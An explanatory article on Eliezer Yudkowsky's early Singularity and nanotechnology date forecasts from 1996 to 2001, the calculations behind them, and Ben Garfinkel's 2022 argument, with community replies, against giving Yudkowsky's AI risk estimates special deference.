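# Yudkowsky's early Singularity dates and the argument over deferring to him

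## The dates Yudkowsky gave between 1996 and 2001, and how he reached them

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (wiki biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He is best known for arguing that AI more capable than humans will probably kill everyone. Between the ages of 17 and 21, he instead believed that such AI was close and that humanity should hurry to build it, and he published several dates for its arrival. He has since disowned his writing from that period, but the dates returned to public debate when the researcher Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), cited them as a reason not to give special weight to Yudkowsky's current estimates of the risk from AI.

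Yudkowsky got the idea of a Singularity from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". He expected the new minds to drive progress themselves, including the design of still better minds, too quickly for humans to foresee what came next. The Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising much the same for thirty years, so he gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by that range, which has not yet ended, in the notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*.

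### The calculation behind 2021 and 2025

On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky announced a web essay, "Staring into the Singularity", in a mailing-list post headed *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). He said he wrote it to emphasize how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and to urge readers to get to the Singularity as fast as they could. His date for the Singularity comes from one short passage, which the blogger Laurel Papworth quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005).

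Yudkowsky began with the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Human engineers produce each doubling, so he restated the rule as a doubling every two years *of work*. Now suppose that AIs as capable as those engineers take over the job. They run on the same computers that they are improving, and a faster computer lets them get through two years' worth of thinking in less calendar time. The rule becomes a doubling every two *subjective* years. The first doubling after AI reaches human level takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on:

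2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

The series has infinitely many terms but adds up to only four years. On paper, computing speed therefore passes every finite value by four years after human-level AI, and Yudkowsky called this endpoint the "Singularity".

To turn that into a calendar date, he needed the year in which computers would match the brain. He told readers to plug in current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, "and the numbers match in: 2021". He did not list those figures in the passage, and he did not say whether 2021 is when the hardware matches the brain or when the series ends.

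*Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), a letter he posted ten days after announcing the essay, gives the missing numbers, or something close to them. Writing to a technologist who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, he argued in six lines that computers double in power every eighteen months, that the brain needs 10^17 operations per second, that current computers manage 10^12, and that the Singularity "will occur in approximately 2025". Closing a gap of 10^5 takes 16.6 doublings, or 25 years at eighteen months each, which ends in late 2021. The accelerating series, which now runs 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 and so on, adds three more years. So he probably expected the hardware in 2021 and the Singularity in 2025.

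This letter is the primary source for 2025, a date that people often attribute to Yudkowsky without a reference. He referred to it again in a January 2001 post, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, as his old "10^17 ops/sec @ 2025 estimate for human equivalence". There he used 2025 as the date for human-level hardware rather than for the end of the series, so he does not seem to have consistently distinguished the two events.

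The essay's original wording is uncertain because Papworth copied the passage in 2005, and Yudkowsky had revised the essay by 2001. The copy gives a doubling time of two years, while the 1996 letter gives eighteen months. With a two-year doubling time, the letter's other figures imply that computers match the brain in 2030. Either Yudkowsky used different figures in the essay, or he changed part of the passage in a later version without changing the year. The letter is better evidence of what he believed in 1996 because it gives its date and its inputs together.

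### What the date depends on

Let T be the doubling time, B the processing power of the brain and C the power of current computers. The number of years until computers match the brain is then

T × log₂(B / C)

Yudkowsky did not publish a test of how much the date changes with the inputs, but the formula makes this easy to calculate. Each tenfold change in B adds or removes about 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date by about 6.6 years at two years per doubling. A thousandfold change shifts it by about 20 years.

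A thousandfold error was well within the range of expert disagreement. Vinge described a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence where a minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, so the gap might be as large as ten orders of magnitude. The two minorities' estimates differed by seven orders of magnitude, which would take 46 years to close if computing power doubled every two years.

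The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Moravec's figure for the brain was 10^14 operations per second. Bostrom took 10^17, the number in Yudkowsky's letter, as an upper bound, the power needed to simulate every neuron individually. He estimated that a supercomputer would reach that upper bound in about 2015 if speeds doubled every twelve months, or about 2024 if they doubled every eighteen. Yudkowsky's date of 2021 was thus in line with the hardware forecasts of the time, but he gave no range.

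The hardware part of the forecast held up well. Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer that ranked first in the world in late 2020, ran at more than 4 × 10^17 operations per second. No Singularity followed within three or four years, which suggests that the error lay in the other assumptions.

One of these was that once hardware is powerful enough, the software will exist too. In the six lines of the letter, AI researchers as good as human ones exist as soon as computers reach 10^17 operations per second, and Yudkowsky allowed no time for anyone to work out how to program them. Vinge, by contrast, had expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", and concluded that self-aware machines would probably arrive only when hardware was well beyond the brain's power. Two years after the letter, Yudkowsky had moved some way toward this view. In *Singularity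 Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) considered how much computing power it would take to create a seed AI, his name for a program able to improve its own design until it surpasses humans. He wrote that it might take a hundred times the power of the brain if programmers had to imitate crudely what they did not understand, or a tenth if they turned out to be more efficient than evolution. That thousandfold range amounts to a difference of some twenty years in the date. He also thought that a seed AI could stall at roughly human level through several further doublings of hardware, though for no more than ten years.

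Another assumption was that factories and experiments speed up along with thought. Producing a faster chip takes thought, but somebody must also build the plant, run the tests and wait for the results. Suppose that three months of each two-year cycle go to physical work that faster thinking cannot shorten. The first ten doublings would then take six years, instead of four in the original series. After that, speed would keep doubling about every three months, which is still very fast, but it would never become infinite.

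The series also depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work. If each takes 50% more work than the last, the steps shrink more slowly and sum to eight years. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, and every step lasts two years.

In the letter, written when he was 17, Yudkowsky called his own arguments "actually totally implausible" and compared them with bacteria in a dish. Bacteria that kept doubling on schedule would outweigh the world within days, and they never do, so in that respect he thought his calculation was too optimistic. He also thought it was too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think. Yet he told his correspondent, without qualification, that "human history ends in less than thirty years", so the letter gives conflicting evidence of how confident he was.

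### The race with nanotechnology

Within a year, he gave a much nearer date. In October 1997 he wrote, in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, that the most probable year was 2008, and that he had used his "oddest calculating method yet". He recalled that the Singularity was estimated for 2035 in 1980 and for 2020 in 1995, so the estimate had moved one year earlier for every year that passed. If that trend continued, the estimated date would match the current date about twelve and a half years after 1995. He found the argument "strangely compelling". Hal Finney, another member of the list, doubted that anyone in 1980 had given a date of 2035, and observed that AI had been twenty to thirty years away since the 1950s. Yudkowsky answered that the 2035 figure was Moravec's and that he was citing it from memory. Even if both dates were correct, two estimates are very little evidence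 for a linear trend.

By 1999 Yudkowsky had a stronger motive for wanting an early date, because he feared the weapons that molecular nanotechnology could make. In this hypothetical technology, described by the engineer Eric Drexler, machines build objects atom by atom. In a 1993 *Wired* article, which Elon University includes in its collection of old predictions, Drexler expected devices to shrink to molecular dimensions around 2015. Yudkowsky's fullest statement of his own dates comes from March 1999 and survives in a reply by another list member, den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. His "most realistic estimate" was 2020 for a seed AI that transcends human intelligence and before 2015 for "nanowar", a war fought with nanotechnology. His most optimistic date for his own seed AI project was 2006, and his earliest for nanowar was 2003.

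The weapons come first in both pairs of dates. This explains Yudkowsky's estimate, in the same message, that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it", and his impatience with anyone who wanted to choose among kinds of Singularity. The alternative to AI was to enhance a human mind until it became superintelligent. He expected the nanotechnology for that in 2025 at the earliest and more realistically in 2040, long after the danger had arrived. Den Otter replied that Yudkowsky overrated nanotechnology and underrated the threat from superintelligent minds, and described a contest between the two as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". Den Otter's position was much closer than Yudkowsky's own to the one that later made Yudkowsky famous.

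Yudkowsky's best-known nanotechnology forecast was that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". Garfinkel quotes the phrase and dates the view to "at least up until 1999". Neither of Yudkowsky's two posts from November 1996 gives a date for nanotechnology, so there is no good reason to think he made this forecast at 17. It belongs with his other statements from 1999 and is consistent with them, since nanotechnology by 2010 would leave a few years for a war before 2015.

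### Targets, and the return of 2008

If the default order of events was fatal, the useful date was the deadline for finishing a seed AI. From 1999 Yudkowsky increasingly wrote about such deadlines, and readers who collect them as predictions confuse the two. When a list member asked in September 1999 where his figure of 2020 came from, he replied in *Re: Singularity?* (1999) that AI researchers would need that long "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have the job done by 2005. The following month he posted a "hoped-for timeline" in *>H: The next 100 months* (1999). In it his institute, which did not yet exist, asks on 5 July 2007 to use one day of the world's spare computing power, and announces the next day that it is testing an AI.

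Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of these targets in a long strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). When he opened it to the public on 1 January 2000, he wrote in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* that the target date was 2010, "assuming we get started soon". In the document, he called 2005 preferable and said 2010 was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for reaching the Singularity ahead of more destructive technologies. He wrote that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly, but that nobody could count on it. He doubted that a private effort would be fast enough and proposed an open-source project that would grow into an industry. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note that much of the plan was obsolete, because a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to do the job with fewer resources.

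The Institute then published a "best guess" that its AI would reach "transhumanity", meaning greater-than-human intelligence, between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but called this "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* gives the full wording. The statement must date from after July 2000, and it closely matches what Yudkowsky was writing on the mailing list in early 2001.

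In January 2001, Jim Fehlinger asked Yudkowsky why his date for the Singularity kept moving. Fehlinger remembered 2035, then 2025, and now it was 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, gave several reasons. Mainly, he had stopped imagining seed AI as the joint work of the whole human race and had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. Nanotechnology had also moved faster than he expected. And he had begun to ask what he needed to do before the Singularity, where earlier he had only joked about never collecting Social Security.

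The remaining reason was that he now thought human-level intelligence needed less computing power. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel a great deal that a fast chip could do one step after another. He pointed out that a spreadsheet program on a 200-hertz processor would also need enormous parallel power, yet nobody would conclude that spreadsheets are hard to compute. On this basis he cut his estimate of the power required by "three or four orders of magnitude". He did not show how that produced 2008, but the old formula comes very close. At eighteen months per doubling, a thousandfold cut moves the date from 2025 to 2010, and a ten-thousandfold cut moves it to 2005. He had also reached 2008 in 1997, but by extrapolating other people's estimates.

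Another list member, Samantha Atkins, asked where she could find the write-up, the evidence and the staffing plan. Yudkowsky conceded that he had said only that he thought he knew how to do it. The project was waiting for tax-exempt status, and would then need a more detailed design, money and engineers. He said he was "not making a career out of" the argument about neurons, and that his responsibility was to pick the best argument he could find and make his best guess. Yet he was already dismissing 2025 as "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". In a little over four years he had moved his central estimate seventeen years earlier, which made it less accurate.

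The table sets out the main dates. His age in the two rows without an exact date is approximate.

| Written | Age | Event | Date given | How he put it | Outcome by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 17 | Singularity | About 2025 | "will occur", from arguments he called "totally implausible" | Did not happen |
| 1996, revised by 2001 | 17 to 21 | Computers match the brain, or Singularity | 2021 | Result of a calculation, with no range | Hardware of the power he assumed existed; no Singularity |
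| October 1997 | 18 | Singularity | 2008 | "most probable", by his "oddest" method | Did not happen |
| March 1999 | 19 | Seed AI surpasses humans | 2020; earliest 2006 | "most realistic estimate" | Did not happen |
| March 1999 | 19 | Nanowar | Before 2015; earliest 2003 | "most realistic estimate" | Did not happen |
| 1999 or somewhat earlier | About 20 | Molecular nanotechnology | By 2010 | "no later than 2010" | Did not happen |
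| January 2000 | 20 | Seed AI project complete | 2010, preferably 2005 | A target, "not the most likely date" | Missed |
| 2000 or 2001 | About 21 | The Institute's AI exceeds human intelligence | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | "only a guess", dependent on funding | Did not happen |
| January 2001 | 21 | Singularity | 2008, with a range up to 2020 | Best guess; 2025 "ridiculously far" off | Did not happen |

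## Garfinkel's 2022 case against special deference

Two decades after Yudkowsky gave these dates, some of them resurfaced in an argument about how far to defer to his judgment on AI. Deferring to someone means moving one's own beliefs or actions towards their view because they hold it, rather than because of their arguments. Patients defer to doctors, and people who hear that AI may kill everyone seldom have the time or training to check the reasoning. When they defer to an expert, they often adopt the expert's credence, which is the probability the expert assigns to a claim.

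A forecaster's credences are worth adopting if they are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that claims given 80% come true about 80% of the time. Nobody can check calibration from a single forecast, and if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Testing someone who makes such a forecast therefore requires looking at their other predictions.

### "Death with Dignity" and the complaint about boasting

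On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on the discussion site LessWrong that his institute had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". Jeffrey Ladish, who disliked the slogan, summarized the post in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In Ladish's summary, Yudkowsky argues that humanity is very likely doomed, because AI alignment (getting AI to pursue what its makers intend) is extremely hard and no one has a plan that could plausibly work. He argues that people should still do whatever most improves the log odds of survival, and that thinking of this as "dying with dignity" will help them do it. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of extinction. On that scale, going from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as much as going from 1% to 2%, so effort still counts when the outlook is terrible.

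Because of the date, some readers took the post for a joke. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, told them in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that Yudkowsky was serious and was arguing against giving up. It is less clear how certain Yudkowsky was. Garfinkel put it at "virtually 100%". One commenter guessed about 95%, and thought the 99.99% figure in circulation applied only if there were no "miracles", meaning that none of Yudkowsky's assumptions proved too pessimistic. Two months after his post, Yudkowsky set out his reasons at length in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He wrote that he was not calling any of the difficulties impossible given a century and unlimited attempts, but he expected people to get only one attempt, and soon.

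In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a LessWrong user called Jotto attacked Yudkowsky's standing as a forecaster. Jotto compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, never gives a date, and takes credit after every fall in the market. Jotto argued that a forecasting track record needs predictions that are registered in advance, have numerical probabilities, are worded so that people will agree whether they came true, and are numerous enough to rule out luck or cherry-picking. Yudkowsky had no such record, yet he had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores probabilistic predictions, for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that he said he had foreseen years before.

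Yudkowsky avoided giving numbers because he thought that naming particular years was "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto answered that practice improves stated probabilities, and that someone who never tests an intuition cannot know how good it is. Jotto also rejected the defence that short-term questions reveal little about thirty-year forecasts, because people who are badly calibrated over three years are unlikely to do better over thirty. But Jotto credited Yudkowsky with agreeing to public bets with the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

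Jotto complained that Yudkowsky had no track record, while Garfinkel, who had drafted most of his post before Jotto's appeared, thought that enough of one existed to be worrying. But hardly anything on Garfinkel's list would meet Jotto's requirements for a track record. Most of the examples are statements without probabilities, so Garfinkel had to judge from their tone how confident Yudkowsky was.

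### The thesis and its limits

Garfinkel had worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. On 19 June 2022, he published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can and often choose careers and donations accordingly. He argued that people estimating the risk from AI should not defer to Yudkowsky more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject.

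Garfinkel's argument would give Yudkowsky's views as much weight as those of any other serious researcher. Garfinkel also recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky was not asking for deference and had often warned against too much of it. He thought readers who must defer would do better to rely on the average view of smart people who have studied the question, though he added that this group may overestimate the risk because of who chooses to join it.

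Garfinkel estimated a "low-to-mid-single-digits probability" of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century. He called this estimate volatile and "still extremely high", and acknowledged that misaligned AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

Practical decisions depend on whether the chance of AI catastrophe is a few per cent or close to 100%. For example, a project to prevent engineered pandemics from ending humanity keeps 95% of its long-term value if AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone first, but only 1% if the chance is 99%. Garfinkel worried about decisions based on a wrong estimate, and also about newcomers becoming anxious and the movement looking irrational or threatening to outsiders. He suspected that many people had picked up their alarm directly or indirectly from Yudkowsky.

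### From past forecasts to a discount

Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and that he had developed many of the original arguments. But Yudkowsky had also made a series of dramatic, confident predictions about technology that were either wrong or poorly supported. Garfinkel took these as signs of a lasting tendency towards overconfidence about dramatic outcomes. Such a tendency would also produce forecasts of near-certain doom, so he gave Yudkowsky's forecast less weight than the same forecast from someone without it. He would have discounted it less if Yudkowsky had shown that he had learned from these errors when making newer forecasts, but Garfinkel found no public sign of this. He concluded that the discount at least cancels the extra weight due to Yudkowsky's experience and originality.

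Garfinkel gave no formula for this discount, but an example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% credence in catastrophe. A cautious expert would warn of catastrophe 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so that expert's warning should raise the reader's credence to 32%. An alarm-prone expert is just as likely to warn of a real danger but also warns 60% of the time when there is no danger, so the same warning should raise it only to 7%. Past false alarms are evidence about which kind of expert the reader is hearing, though one or two are too few to establish that expert's false-alarm rate.

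Even if the examples show that Yudkowsky is overconfident, they give much weaker support for giving his views only the same weight as other people's. The discount for overconfidence could be smaller or larger than the credit he deserves for his experience, and the examples don't show which.

### The two examples Garfinkel called fairly clear-cut

Garfinkel's most important example is Yudkowsky's belief, around 1999, that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would by default lead to extinction. Garfinkel found this strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's 2022 forecast, because both times Yudkowsky was far more certain than most people that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone. Yudkowsky had also thought hard about the subject, belonged to the community that discussed it, and helped found an institute partly because of it. Garfinkel could not find out when Yudkowsky dropped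 the belief. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky was only about twenty, but did not think that was young enough to ignore the episode.

How close the analogy is depends on how sure Yudkowsky was of extinction itself, rather than its date. The passage Garfinkel quotes speaks of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of a technology able to destroy the planet. Bensinger pointed out that this might mean only that somebody would certainly misuse it, which is a much more reasonable claim than that the misuse would certainly kill everyone. In a March 1999 message that Garfinkel did not cite, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, which favours Garfinkel's reading. But 30% is far from the near-zero chance he gave in 2022, and in 1999 he expected the threat to come from people with weapons and saw superintelligent AI as the rescue.

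Garfinkel's other clear-cut example is Yudkowsky's belief that his own small team had a substantial chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, by about 2010. Garfinkel cared about both the date and Yudkowsky's opinion of his own ideas. The institute had promoted Flare, a planned programming language for seed AI, with the sentence "There are concepts in Flare that have never been seen before." Yudkowsky had also written long designs for a thinking machine, and by about 2005 he was telling prospective recruits that a successor to one of these designs might allow a few brilliant people to build it. Garfinkel admitted that he had not properly read the designs, but he knew of no promising later work built on them and inferred that they had failed.

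Yudkowsky's defenders conceded much of this. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, recalled finding the premise of Flare "ludicrous" at the time, but said almost no effort went into it. Gwern thought the theoretical papers had lasting value because they dealt with making AI safe, a problem that later methods had not solved. Bensinger said the published forecast was more hedged than Garfinkel's summary, but still called it "very dumb" to have believed that the institute's first untested idea would lead to AGI.

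Garfinkel cites neither 2021, the date Yudkowsky calculated in 1996, nor 2025 as an example. His case does not depend on how anyone reads that calculation.

### The disputed examples

Garfinkel gave three more examples of forecasts or arguments that he thought looked overconfident but had not been clearly refuted. One comes from the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes days to months. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement," in which a small team finds some deep insights, writes an AI that can reprogram itself, and sets off an intelligence explosion. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and to accumulated content, or data.

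Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's reasons were too weak to support such an extreme scenario. Yudkowsky had argued that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, that the brain does not look very complicated, that a modest change in brain design separates humans from chimpanzees, and that a process as simple as natural selection produced the human mind. Garfinkel replied that a short program might well be enough for human-level intelligence but still need enormous computing power to train. Garfinkel overstated the forecast in one respect. He wrote in his main text that Yudkowsky allowed that the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. The exchange in his footnote shows that Hanson brought up that number, and that Yudkowsky said it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end of the process, after some years of slower progress.

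Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he still expected sudden and localized progress, and that Christiano had judged Hanson's predictions especially bad. Christiano corrected him, saying that he had criticized Hanson's predictions about when AI would arrive but had also listed several ways in which the world looked more like Hanson's picture, particularly on whether progress would be continuous and spread across many groups. Christiano mostly agreed with Garfinkel on this example, and Habryka edited his comment.

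Gwern took Yudkowsky's side for a different reason. Modern AI uses simple, general designs that take a few dozen lines of code and replace whole fields of specialized software, whereas Hanson had expected many separate modules. Bensinger agreed that Hanson had done badly, but thought that Yudkowsky had overrated the chance of finding a clean, understandable design and had therefore underrated how much computing AGI would need. Garfinkel acknowledged that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Who did better therefore depends on which part of the debate one judges. The idea that AGI could be built in a basement has fared worst, since companies with vast data centres build the leading systems, though that does not settle how fast the last stage will go.

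Another example is Yudkowsky's confidence in the early arguments for AI risk. He recalled a credence in doom of around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thought the arguments of the time could not support it, largely because they assumed a fast takeoff without enough justification. Habryka answered that the arguments work about as well if takeoff lasts four years as if it lasts a week, and that his own credence in doom was above 50%. Garfinkel then cited a 2016 exchange in which Yudkowsky listed rapid capability gains among his premises. Habryka accepted as a core premise that takeoff would last between a week and ten years, so they mainly disagreed about how short a takeoff the arguments had required.

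The remaining example involves coherence arguments, which start from results such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under that theorem, an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some quantity, its utility. Yudkowsky put an argument of this type near the front of a 2016 introduction to AI risk. Maximizing a utility function does not by itself imply a desire for power, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function, if only one that assigns a high value to exactly that behaviour. This is the weak point in a tempting version of the argument, which holds that intelligence leads to consistency, consistency to maximizing a utility function, and maximizing a utility function to seeking power and resources for almost any purpose.

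Garfinkel cited Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, for the objection. Shah clarified that he rejected only that version of the argument. He wrote that people will build AI to achieve things, so it may well have separate beliefs and goals, and bad goals could then be deadly. He was more sympathetic to this argument, though much less than Yudkowsky seemed to be. He thought the 2016 talk would lead most listeners to the faulty version, as similar rhetoric had once led him, but that it could also be a short statement of the better one. Because it is unclear which argument Yudkowsky was relying on, the talk is poor evidence that he was overconfident.

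### What Garfinkel took back, and what he kept

Garfinkel had warned that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something. After the discussion he posted a long comment on what he had got right and wrong. His largest concession was that readers could fairly call the central thesis "importantly under-supported". He had claimed that Yudkowsky's poor forecasts at least offset his experience and originality, but had done little to show it. He wrote that he should have either defended that judgment or presented the post simply as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's risk estimates are.

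Garfinkel also regretted not having explained where the examples came from. A few years earlier he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and formed the impression that Yudkowsky acted on a dramatic, confident belief about technology at each stage of his career. He kept meeting people who thought Yudkowsky's record exceptionally good. "Death with Dignity" prompted him to publish, and he chose the examples that came to mind first. When he realized he could not show that they were representative, he stopped claiming they were and labelled them "cherry-picked".

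Garfinkel would also make two smaller revisions to the disputed examples. In the takeoff example, he would make it clearer that he was criticizing the high confidence that supporters of a fast takeoff had in the early or mid-2000s, before they had dealt with obvious counterarguments. He would add caveats to the coherence example or perhaps remove it.

Garfinkel did not withdraw the charge of bias. He still thought it very unusual, even for a precocious young person, to decide that a new technology would probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organization to deal with it. He also thought this was very similar to what Yudkowsky was doing in 2022. He maintained that people should discuss influential thinkers' track records in public, since readers need them to decide whom to defer to. He repeated that exaggerated fear does harm, and added that there was a small chance it would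 lead someone to do something drastic and destructive.

Garfinkel still believed that deference to Yudkowsky shaped many people's views, and cited the strong reaction to "Death with Dignity", a post with few new arguments. Bensinger objected that Yudkowsky had explained his reasons in hundreds of thousands of words over the previous months and years. Another commenter doubted that many readers had read them all. The reaction alone cannot show how much of it was deference, because some readers already knew the arguments.

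Garfinkel's last two points were about how much credit a pioneer deserves. He argued that being first to take an idea seriously is some reason for trust, but that a person can also be early through overconfidence. He gave the example of someone who in 2020 put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. Other people would raise their estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine, but 50% might still have been far too high. He also did not think Yudkowsky's good influence on the world was a reason to defer to him. Yudkowsky's beliefs would have been just as accurate, he argued, if Yudkowsky had published nothing and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into readers' heads. One commenter partly disagreed, arguing that choosing to publish those ideas was itself a correct judgment about what mattered.

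Habryka welcomed the comment but challenged the phrase "at each stage" of Yudkowsky's career, because the only two examples he found persuasive came from the same early stage. The later examples count as errors only for readers who already share much of Garfinkel's view of AI, so for everyone else the only evidence of a lasting bias is what Yudkowsky believed at about twenty.

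## Whether forecasts this old are good evidence

Habryka's complaint leaves Garfinkel's case resting mostly on what Yudkowsky believed at about twenty. In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, commenters argued for discounting those beliefs because Yudkowsky was young, he has since disowned them, Garfinkel had picked out the bad ones, and nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. One commenter also argued that a date Yudkowsky gave in 1999 for AI was close to right.

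### Age

Habryka compared citing the nanotechnology forecast to digging up someone's old school essays. He recalled believing at school that the American economy would collapse because the government was setting up a global surveillance state, and that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. He was confident that if he went back that far, he could find crazier opinions than Yudkowsky's from every leading figure in effective altruism. Another commenter objected that twenty is a normal age for a third-year university student, and that the movement takes many people of that age seriously. Habryka explained that he had gone to school in Germany and was still in school at nineteen.

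Garfinkel, who posts on the forum as bmg, distinguished between an offhand opinion picked up from other people and an unusual belief that someone reaches after long reflection and then founds an institute to act on. He also expected people's thinking in their early twenties to be a fair guide to their later thinking, even if its quality improves.

Founding an institute shows that Yudkowsky was sincere and confident, but not necessarily that he was biased. Bensinger thought the comparison reflected worse on the school student, who holds an alarming belief and does nothing about it. Habryka said he had acted on his own fears and spent much of his time as a teenager protecting privacy and helping to found a hackerspace. Another commenter argued that people who work on preventing the end of the world will usually leave only for another job that seems to do the same, so such a move is little evidence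 about their temperament. This could explain why Yudkowsky went on to work on another threat to humanity, but not why he became so certain of it. Garfinkel himself works on AI risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent.

Yudkowsky's youth excuses only part of his record, since he was about 25 when he told prospective recruits that a few brilliant people might be able to build AGI. Garfinkel also had a good reason to rely on old examples, because forecasts about transformative technology take decades to test. As a result, the forecasts that anyone can score are old ones, which are the weakest evidence of how Yudkowsky thinks today.

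### What Yudkowsky has said about his mistakes

On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as "written by a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". One commenter replied that disowning an opinion does not erase a bad prediction from a track record. Another added that if Yudkowsky can disavow his mistakes, so can everyone else. Habryka answered that a forecaster's response to a mistake is evidence too, and that someone who blames a failed prediction on bad luck and would reason the same way again deserves less trust than someone who changed their methods.

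Garfinkel replied by asking whether Yudkowsky had "visibly learned". He had looked for a post in which Yudkowsky explained what he had learned about forecasting AI from his years of worrying about nanotechnology. He found none, though he said he might have missed one.

Bensinger pointed to a 20,000-word series of autobiographical essays with titles such as "My Childhood Death Spiral", "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", and asked what error critics still wanted Yudkowsky to write about. Garfinkel had already written in his post that these essays mainly explore why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about misaligned AI. In December 1998, for example, Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally.

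Yudkowsky's regret about ignoring the danger of AI is different from regret about the dates, because he would have had just as much reason for it if AI had arrived on schedule. The essays therefore do little to answer Garfinkel, who wanted to know whether Yudkowsky had worked out why he expected nanotechnology by 2010. If anything, someone who decides that his great error was fearing AI too little has a reason to become more alarmed.

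In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) came closer to discussing the dates. The essay is an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec predicting in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. In it, Yudkowsky attacks dating AI by comparing computers with brains and other biological systems, which the subtitle calls "The Trick That Never Works". He had used this method himself at 17 to reach his earliest dates, 2021 and 2025, so the essay amounts to a rejection of it.

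In one passage, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, appears as a character and brings up "a certain teenaged futurist" who had made predictions of his own. The character Eliezer is reluctant to discuss him, because he dislikes people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better. He concedes that the subject is relevant and quotes the forecasts from 1999, which were 2020 for a seed AI and before 2015 for nanowar. Another character mocks the futurist for not giving a probability distribution. Eliezer replies that almost nobody did so in 1999, and jokes that he had not yet told the forerunners of effective altruism to do it.

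Habryka read this as a straightforward admission of error. Yudkowsky does concede that the dates were wrong and came from "basically bad thought processes". He also praises his younger self for making forecasts that could plainly fail, rather than hiding the same bad reasoning behind a wide distribution. But the passage does not explain what was wrong with the reasoning, and he says only that he may write about it separately. His historical excuse is also weak. One commenter noted that Hanson was writing about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996. Vinge had given a range of dates in 1993.

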